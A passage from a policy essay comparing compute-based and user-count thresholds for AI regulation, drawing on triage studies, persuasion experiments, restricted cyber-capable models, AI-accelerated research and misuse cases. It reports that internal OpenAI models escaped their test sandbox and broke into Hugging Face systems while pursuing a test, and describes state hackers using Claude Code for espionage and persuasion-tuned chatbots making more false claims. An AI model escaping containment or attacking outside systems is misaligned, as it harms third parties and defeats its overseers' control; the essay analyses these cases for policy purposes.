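The dispute also shows how easily people confuse a feature's reach with the whole service's. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, the researchers' press release, says about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day. But OpenAI's figure of 40 million was for health questions across all of ChatGPT. The health feature became widely available to American users only in July, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

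### Other models and other question formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the original instructions, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency 81.8% of the time, compared with 80.0% for ChatGPT Health on the same versions. The best model scored 85.8% and the worst 80.8%, so the choice of model made little difference.

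The original test required a single-letter answer and forbade follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues varied both the wording of the case and the format of the answer. The format mattered much more in the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
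| As a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might put it | One letter | 21% |

The 50% figure makes the free-text answers look more alarming than they were. Typically, a model told the patient with suspected ketoacidosis to get medical care that day, check their blood sugar at once, and go to the emergency department if it was high or they couldn't check it. The AI graders scored only the main recommendation, so they counted this answer as a missed emergency. Three-fifths of all free-text answers were conditional in this way, and because the test ended after one message, it couldn't show what would happen when the patient replied.

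Doctors also disagree about the right answers. Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send one of the asthma patients to an emergency department. The physician who checked the results for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think the asthma cases clearly required it. Asthma accounted for 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 missed emergencies. Excluding asthma, it missed five of 32 emergencies, or 16%.

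Instructions improved the scores more than using a stronger model did. When the researchers told the models to think like a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition is from how soon it needs care, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 90.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 88.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.7% without extended reasoning and 81.7% with it. These figures come from a single run, so the ranking could easily change, but they provide no evidence that longer reasoning automatically makes a model safer for patients.

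OpenAI said in June, based on its own evaluation, that GPT-5.5 Instant was better at recognising urgent cases and asking for missing context. The Oxford trial suggests that asking for context is the skill that matters most.

### What patients would have done otherwise

Wide use multiplies good advice as well as bad. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, according to Medical Economics, when the alternative may be a web search or waiting until morning. Other online services make mistakes too. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini sent all five emergency cases to hospital, while the British health service's online symptom checker offered a call with a nurse for one of them, a sudden form of glaucoma. The chatbots were overcautious about a kidney infection. Five emergencies are far too few to rank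 the services, but they show why chatbots should be compared with what people use instead.

A chatbot can give a lot of bad advice and still save lives. Suppose 20,000 people with an emergency consult one each week, and 6,000 of them (30%) would have waited too long to seek care without it. If the chatbot wrongly tells 20% to wait and everyone follows its advice, 4,000 people wait too long, which is 2,000 fewer than without it. Counting only the chatbot's errors would miss this reduction.

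Nobody knows whether the real balance looks like this. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published studies, notes that research on whether people follow chatbots' medical advice mostly measures what they intend to do rather than what they do. For automated triage in primary care, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four eligible studies, all of older systems that follow fixed rules.

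A trial that followed patients could measure the balance, but it would need a very large number of participants because emergencies are rare. A service with 230 million weekly health users could recruit enough people, while a small company probably couldn't. This is a reason to require outcome studies from the most popular services, even if their models are not the riskiest.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

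The most capable models may also be the most persuasive, and therefore the most dangerous. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* later that year, tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. They rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had not had a persuasive conversation.

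| Change | Extra shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o's version of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Selecting the most persuasive reply, in open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference came from post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run. OpenAI's tuning of one model had more effect than the 3.2-point gain predicted from using a hundred times more compute. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable effect of size among models that companies had tuned in their own ways.

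The researchers also did their own tuning by training a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the predictor picked the one with the highest predicted effect. An open model gains 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so it would need about 29 times more compute to match the gain from this method.

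### More facts, fewer of them true

The most persuasive chatbots filled their conversations with checkable claims. Across all the experiments, fact-checking software rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its claims were also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older version's.

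False claims don't seem to be what makes a model persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A model that has to produce many facts may run out of true ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot combining the most effective persuasion methods would shift people's views by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, and between six and seven of them would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

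### A small model tuned to persuade

Selecting replies raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop, from about six points to about nine. This made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4o and a thirteenth of the EU's threshold.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the predictor that chose Llama's replies was a version of GPT-4o. Someone copying the method would have to train a predictor from an open model, which might work less well, or use OpenAI's tuning service, which OpenAI could deny them. They would also need thousands of conversations as training data. These obstacles would stop an amateur,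 but probably not a government or a well-funded campaign.

A compute threshold would miss such a system. In the EU, only developers of models with systemic risk have to test for harmful manipulation, and Llama 3.1 8B is far too small to be presumed to pose that risk. Lowering the threshold would help little, because the developer of an open model can't control how other people tune it.

Counting users works no better if the campaign hides the model behind fake accounts on a social network. The people arguing with those accounts don't know they are using a model, and the campaign won't report them to a regulator as users. The campaign could also succeed by reaching 50,000 well-chosen voters, far fewer than any user threshold would require.

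Rules based on purpose fit this case better. The AI Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote as high-risk, whatever the model's size or audience. People running a covert campaign from abroad would ignore that rule, but they would still need a place to reach voters. The Digital Services Act already requires large social networks to assess risks to elections, including those from fake accounts, whichever model writes the messages.

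### From experiments to elections

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's original effect on their opinions remained. Talking to GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

But the participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled arguments about politics with a chatbot, and this may limit a chatbot's influence more than any weakness in the model. Suppose a conversation moves someone's opinion by ten points, four of which remain a month later. Average opinion would then have moved by 0.04 points if 1% of voters had such a conversation, and by 1.2 points if 30% did. A popular chatbot with a political slant could therefore shift opinion more in total than a much more persuasive one that few people talk to.

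Hause Lin, one of Hackenburg's co-authors, led similar experiments before elections. In the United States in 2024, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. These figures measure what participants said about the candidates, not election results.

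Measuring an effect on an election result is much harder, because nobody can rerun the election without the chatbots. The best evidence would come from a campaign that offered its chatbot only in districts chosen at random, so researchers could compare the votes there with those in other districts.

### Capability and harm per user

As models improve, the harms that shrink most clearly are those caused by a lack of knowledge. Among the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tuned in the same way, the larger ones made more accurate claims. Greater knowledge should also help a chatbot recognise a rare disease, as long as the patient mentions the right symptoms.

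Many other harms depend on how a company designs and tunes its product, including needless referrals to doctors, an unreliable crisis banner, flattery, and giving the same advice to millions of people. A more capable model may come with better design, but only if the company works on the problem. GPT-4.5 took several times more compute than GPT-4o, yet more than 30% of its claims in one of the persuasion experiments were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model.

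Persuasion is the clearest case of a harm that grows with capability, at least among models with the same tuning. But it grows slowly, and a company can raise or lower a model's persuasiveness by a larger amount by changing how it tunes the model.

Total harm can rise even when harm per answer falls. Between January and June 2026, the number of people asking ChatGPT about health each week rose from about 200 million to 230 million. If each person asked as many questions as before, the rate of harmful answers would have had to fall by 13% to keep their total number the same. Harm also depends on how much users trust the model. Suppose four answers in 10,000 are dangerous, but users check half of those with a professional and don't act on them. If a better model halves the error rate and its users stop checking, they still act on two dangerous answers in 10,000.

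A threshold based on capability can put the heavier duties on the safer product when the harm shrinks as models improve. Suppose two chatbots each answer 50 million health questions a month. One uses an old, cheap model that gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 answers, or 5,000 times a month. The other uses a frontier model that does so once in 50,000 answers, or 1,000 times a month. Only the frontier model would cross the threshold.

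## Powerful models that few people can use

A chatbot that gives bad medical advice harms people one answer at a time, so the number of answers matters. With a model that can break into computer networks, one user may be enough to cause serious harm, and the victims may never have used the model. Before release, a model has no outside users, although the developer's own staff may already be using it on their hardest problems.

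The evidence for this argument is uneven. Tests have shown that some models with few or no outside users have alarming abilities, but most of the recorded harm comes from small groups misusing models that anyone can buy.

### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make it generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The model was meant to help them find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

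Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Within weeks, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many of them.

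Access has changed several times since.

| Date in 2026 | Change in access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 outside partners and more than 40 other organisations get Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches off the successor, Mythos 5, for all customers after a US government order |
| 21 August | Business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their code but can't give it other instructions |
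| 6 October | Security teams can apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models |
| November | Vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2 |

The June order also covered Fable 5, a version of the model that Anthropic had just released to the public with safeguards to block hacking. The government barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those on Anthropic's own staff, and the company disabled both for everyone to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed worried about a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic objected that such a narrow weakness should not lead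 to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government later lifted the controls.

Mythos Preview would not have stood out by its number of users. After access expanded on 2 June, about 200 organisations had the model, and they would have needed an average of 225,000 users each to reach the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Yet Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

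Counting users has since become even harder. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. A law that counted users by model would combine Mythos's small number of vetted specialists with Fable's huge public audience, while under a law that counted them by service, the version with fewer safeguards would have fewer users.

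### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and software updates, so a new way to break it could affect people who have never used AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind.

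Anthropic and OpenAI announced more serious findings on 5 December. In a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said that while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in some of the algorithms that keep internet traffic secure. Because the flaws are mathematical, they have existed for as long as the algorithms themselves. The companies reported the flaws to the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

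The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that three American federal agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat from the flaws. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Both descriptions could be right if the attacks are too expensive to use widely but cheap enough to expose a few valuable secrets. Outsiders can't check this because nobody has named the affected algorithms. The two companies are moving their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned, which suggests they take the problem seriously.

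Nobody has reported an attack that uses these weaknesses, but models that had no outside users were able to find them. Restricting the models doesn't fully contain the danger. Someone with a written description of an attack might be able to carry it out without either model, and since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could do the same.

### AI research inside Anthropic

A developer can also use a model to build its successors. This may harm nobody directly, but it makes any dangers from later models arrive sooner, leaving less time to prepare. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined this practice at Anthropic between August and October 2026 by interviewing employees and studying internal data on computing power, test scores and the use of AI.

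METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is an index of many benchmarks that METR found rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

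Readers can check only part of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the evidence could help other developers move faster.

If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on both training compute and the efficiency of the methods used to train it. If compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Better methods in turn require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these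 matter equally:

progress in methods ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

With the same computing power, doubling this progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that labour and computing power are equally important. If labour counted for two-thirds and computing power for one-third, the same progress would take only about three to five times the labour. Even that would greatly change how a few thousand people at one company work.

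Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. The company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

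The acceleration is hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The faster trend is clear only when internal models are included. Counting Claude's users would not reveal it either, because the count would be the same whether Anthropic's staff used an internal model to tidy their notes or to design its successor.

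### Attacks by small groups

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers used its programming tool, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the operational work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude made mistakes that slowed the attackers, such as reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as a discovery.

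The attackers were a tiny fraction of Claude's users, and they used a commercial product that Anthropic had not reserved for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes later operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The groups behind them included suspected state hackers, criminals and spyware vendors, and they also used Anthropic's ordinary models. The only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation.

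This record modestly supports restricted release, since nobody is known to have used Mythos for an attack. But Mythos was available outside Anthropic for less than five months of that period, and the company can report only the misuse it detects.

Reports of AI-assisted attacks are becoming more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, lists 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. The model carried out at least part of the attack with some autonomy in 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases. The tracker counts published reports, so part of the increase may come from companies looking harder for attacks. It lists AI use as confirmed in about half of its cases since 2023, and most cases have only one independent publisher as a source.

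Nobody seems to have measured how much AI has added to the damage from cybercrime. Anthropic estimates that all cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year, but acknowledges that the total is hard to estimate. If AI had raised it by 1%, the extra damage would be $5 billion a year, which is far too small to detect in such a rough figure.

### A break-in by an internal model

In July 2026, a model that outsiders couldn't use caused harm. During internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to a research model that only the company used. The model was trying to solve the test, and nobody had told it to attack another company.

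Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The safeguards around the model were weaker than those around OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had disabled some of them so the tests would measure the models' full abilities. It found that the guardrails it uses for customers would have flagged the activity as unsafe. There are good reasons to test a model without its safeguards, but a model can be at its most dangerous during those tests, when it has no outside users.

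### Biological weapons

No one seems to have reported a biological attack made possible by AI, so almost all the evidence comes from tests. Anthropic does list biological misuse among the activities it disrupted, and this again involved ordinary models.

Models do very well on written tests of expert knowledge. In 2025 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its partners gave virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory problems in their own specialities. The virologists answered about 22% correctly, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3, released that April, answered about 44% correctly and beat 94% of the virologists.

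That advantage did not carry over clearly to a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. It published the results in February 2026. One group could use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted a series of harmless tasks that require skills relevant to making a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

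This null result deserves a lot of weight because the trial measured novices' hands-on work, which is closer than any written test to the fear that they could make a weapon. The Oxford trial of medical advice similarly found a large gap between the knowledge in the models and what people managed to do with their help. Anyone who cites a model's test score as evidence that it could help novices make a weapon has to explain why there wouldn't be a similar gap.

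But the trial was too small to rule out a real effect. So few people finished that the trial would have needed more than 300 in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. When the researchers combined the tasks, they estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 (a slight hindrance) to 2.6 (a substantial benefit).

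Novices benefit more from models when the work stays on a computer. In another randomised study, published by Scale AI and SecureBio in February 2026, novices attempted written and computational biology problems. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. The models in this study also dated from 2025. Together, the two results suggest that models of that generation made it much easier for novices to know what to do, but helped them much less with doing it.

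In February, an international group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio published the International AI Safety Report 2026. It notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it is much weaker evidence of danger than tests showing that the models could provide such help.

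All of this research predates Mythos. Anthropic now restricts Mythos 5.2, partly because of its abilities in biology. It reports that the model scored 85.1% on a protein-design test, up from 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. Researchers need the same skill to develop medicines. The score doesn't show whether a novice could do more in a laboratory than novices could in 2025, but it does mean the null result may not apply to the best current models. The trial also doesn't show how much a model would help a trained biologist, who would start with the practical skills the novices lacked.

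### Forecasts

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. This forecast already looks partly right. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned a broad release but limited the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

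In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of these companies sell security products and so gain from such warnings, but they also see more attacks than most people do.

Cotra's forecast goes much further. If faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding and that nothing, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, slows it down.

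These forecasts are weaker evidence than the record of espionage, but waiting for recorded harm is a poor policy when the harm might be a single disaster. A contested forecast, like a crude measure, may justify duties that cost little compared with training a model, such as testing it and guarding its weights, but it doesn't justify a ban.

### Restricted release as a safety measure

Developers can reply that restricting access to a model is a safety measure, so the law should require less of companies that do it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is highest when people can instruct a model directly, because they can try to steer it towards an attack. The risk is much lower if they receive only a finished product, such as repaired code. A developer can also vet a few hundred organisations more carefully than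 millions of strangers. Delaying wider release also gives defenders time. By June, the first partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws.

Another argument concerns incentives. A developer loses sales when it restricts a model. If its legal duties are the same for fifty customers as for fifty million, the law gives it no reason to accept that loss.

These arguments are good, but they apply only to the risk from outside users. To use invented numbers, suppose each member of the public who can use a model has a one in 10 billion chance per year of causing a disaster with it. With 100 million users, that risk is about 1% a year. Suppose also that theft or the company's own use has a 0.1% chance per year of causing a disaster.

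| | Risk from outside users | Risk from theft and internal use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million users | 1% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 10,000 users | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.1001% |
| No outside users | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Restricting the model to 10,000 people reduces its risk by a factor of about eleven, but it reduces the number of users by a factor of 10,000. A law that reduced duties in proportion to users would therefore reduce them far too much. Almost all the remaining risk comes from theft and internal use, so keeping the model from those 10,000 people as well would barely change it.

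A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any safeguards, which could quickly undo a restriction. The case of illicit distillation shows that people are already trying to copy these models' abilities from their answers. Anthropic says the main bottleneck is now checking, reporting and fixing flaws. A partner doing defensive work may therefore hold a long list of serious, unrepaired flaws, which would be another target because an attacker could use it without the model.

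Restrictions also tend to be temporary. Fable 5 reached the public only about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By November, Mythos 5.2 cost about a third as much per token as Mythos Preview had in April. Anthropic's tests suggest that the gap in ability between its restricted and public models can close quickly. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6% on a test of hacking skills with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. Safeguards are the main barrier keeping the public from those abilities, and Anthropic expects people to eventually find general ways around them.

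Restricted release therefore justifies lightening only the duties that concern the public. A company with 200 vetted customers doesn't need the same systems for detecting misuse as one with millions of anonymous users, but it does need the same protection against theft. It may also need closer supervision of its internal tests than a company that only sells a finished chatbot. California's SB 53 takes this approach in part, by requiring large developers to report on the risks of using their models internally.

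The lighter duties would also have to end when access widens. Anthropic could give Mythos 5.2 to thousands more organisations without training it further, so its duties would stay the same under a law based only on training compute. If the developer had to update its risk assessment before each expansion, the regulator could see whether the safeguards had improved enough for the larger group.

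## What the cases show about choosing a trigger

The table shows how the EU's two triggers, 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute and 45 million monthly users, apply to six cases of harm or danger. The last column contains an assessment of the duties that each trigger imposes under the AI Act and the Digital Services Act.

| Case | Does the compute test cover it? | Does the user test cover it? | Do the duties address the harm? |
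|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and users in distress | Probably, but the duties began after the flattering update | Yes, but 16 months after the update | Compute duties: hardly. User duties: partly |
| Grok's sexualised images | Grok's main model yes, small undressing apps no | Yes, because X is large enough | Compute duties: hardly. User duties: yes, but they didn't prevent the harm |
| Character.AI | Probably not | Probably not | Neither set applies; rules for companion chatbots fit better |
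| Similar advice from many chatbots | Yes for the leading models | Only for the largest services | Neither set compares different companies' answers |
| Health answers | Yes for frontier models, no for old, cheap ones | Yes for the largest services, if the law covers chat | Compute duties: hardly. User duties: largely |
| Restricted frontier models | Almost certainly | No | Compute duties: mostly |

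The compute test covers at least some models in five of the six cases, because the most popular chatbots usually run on frontier models. But its duties address the main harm only for restricted frontier models. According to CSIS, laws and codes for frontier AI largely share a focus on dangerous capabilities and catastrophic outcomes. The user test covers fewer cases, but its duties are better suited to them.

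In most of these cases, the choice of duties mattered more than the choice of trigger. The EU's code of practice requires a developer to assess four listed risks and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. If that list had included harm to users in mental distress, the compute threshold would have worked much better for a model like GPT-4o.

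The level of the threshold also matters. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would not have covered any known model of GPT-4o's generation, since Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above that level in early 2025.

These six cases are not a fair sample, so counting how many favor each trigger can't show which would protect more people. The harms of wide use have mostly happened in public, while the worst danger from restricted models has never happened.

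### Comparing everyday harm with a catastrophe

A rough comparison uses two formulas:

yearly harm from wide use = users × chance of harm per user × severity

yearly harm from a catastrophe = chance per year × size

If only deaths count, the severity is one death per person harmed. All the numbers below are assumptions.

| Assumption | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|
| A billion users, one extra death per 10 million | 100 |
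| A 0.1% yearly chance of a million deaths | 1,000 |
| A 0.001% yearly chance of a million deaths | 10 |

At the higher probability, the catastrophe's expected harm is ten times the chatbot's, and at the lower one it is a tenth. The two are equal if the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000.

Nobody has measured the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and a few years without one tell us little about it. Five years without a catastrophe would be 99.5% likely if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and 99.995% likely if it were 0.001%. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. Capability tests and near misses are better evidence, but people still have to judge how much weight to give them.

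Nobody has measured the chatbot's death rate either, and small effects may be impossible to measure directly. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year, so one extra death per 10 million people is an increase of one part in 900. To have a good chance of detecting it, a year-long trial would need about 140 billion people in each group. Detecting a 10% increase would take about 17 million people per group. A service with a billion users has enough people for that trial, but deliberately exposing half the participants to a more dangerous chatbot would be indefensible.

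Still, national statistics limit how wrong an estimate of the chatbot's harm can be. If it had raised suicides among its users by half, those statistics would probably show it. No past data limit estimates of the chance of a catastrophe in this way.

A harm with a lower expected toll can be the better one to tackle first if it is easier to prevent. A test for flattery that halved the chatbot's toll would save 50 lives a year, while a security rule that removed 2% of the larger catastrophe risk would save 20. Legislators need estimates of how well each duty works, and these are as scarce as estimates of the harm.

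Multiplication also leaves out harm to society as a whole. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* lists four marks of systemic risk: wide scale, collective harm greater than the sum of harms to individuals, possible irreversibility, and connections that spread a failure in ways nobody can fully predict. If millions of people lost trust in elections, the damage would be greater than the sum of each person's loss of trust. A disaster that killed a million people at once would be worse than a million separate deaths because it could also destroy the hospitals and governments that survivors rely on.

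### Many people at small risk

In 1985 the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. In a town of 100,000, for example, 5,000 people might have a 4% chance of falling ill and the rest a 0.5% chance. The high-risk group would then produce 200 cases and everyone else 475, so treating only the high-risk group would miss 70% of the cases. *Combating Disease Mongering* explains that Rose concluded that slightly reducing everyone's risk could achieve more than concentrating on the people at highest risk.

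In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a group of people for 29 years and concluded that most future dementia cases will come from people at normal risk. Most people at high risk did not develop dementia during the study.

Rose's argument doesn't hold for every disease. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that targeting the high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases occur in that group. If the 5,000 people in the example had a 20% chance of falling ill, they would account for 1,000 of the 1,475 cases.

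The same reasoning applies within a chatbot's user base. Of a billion users, perhaps 1.5 million show signs of suicidal planning in a given week. Nobody knows how deaths caused by the chatbot would divide between this group and everyone else, but if it caused one death per 30,000 people in the first group and one per 20 million in the second, each group would suffer about 50 deaths. Safeguards that switch on only when someone is plainly in crisis would miss half the deaths, even though people in crisis face several hundred times the risk.

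Rose also saw disadvantages in measures aimed at everyone. One, according to *Combating Disease Mongering*, was that everyone is exposed to the side effects but each person has only a small chance of benefiting. A safeguard that prevented 100 deaths among a billion users would affect 10 million people for each life it saved. That is fine if users barely notice the safeguard, but not if it also stops the chatbot from answering useful medical questions, since some people would then miss advice that could have saved them.

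Rose also worried that people see little reason to change their habits for a tiny personal benefit. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* argues that money and political attention therefore tend to go to high-risk groups. This problem is smaller for chatbots, because a developer can reduce the risk for all its users with one update, without asking them to do anything.

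However, the analogy doesn't justify regulating popular chatbots before powerful restricted models. Epidemiologists can count cases in both of Rose's groups, but nobody has a count of AI catastrophes to compare with the harm from chatbots. A heart attack also directly harms only the person who has it, whereas one misuse of a powerful model might harm a million people. Small risks can add up to a large toll, but that doesn't establish that the toll exceeds a risk of unknown size.

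### Four kinds of threshold

In September 2024 California's governor asked a group of academics how the state should govern frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sorts thresholds by what they measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example | When a developer can know the result |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | Before training |
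| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate |
| The model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | After training |
| The impact | Number of users, or use in hiring and health | After release |

They recommend starting from the law's purpose. If legislators want to protect start-ups, they can use revenue or the number of employees. If they fear misuse, they can test for the relevant abilities. If they fear large-scale harm from widespread use, they can measure impact. Training compute "should not be used alone" and works best as a first filter.

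Bommasani and colleagues also ask whether outsiders can check a measurement. They warn that if companies decide for themselves whether a law covers them, many may do nothing, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York. User counts are more vulnerable to this problem than compute because only the company has the usage data.

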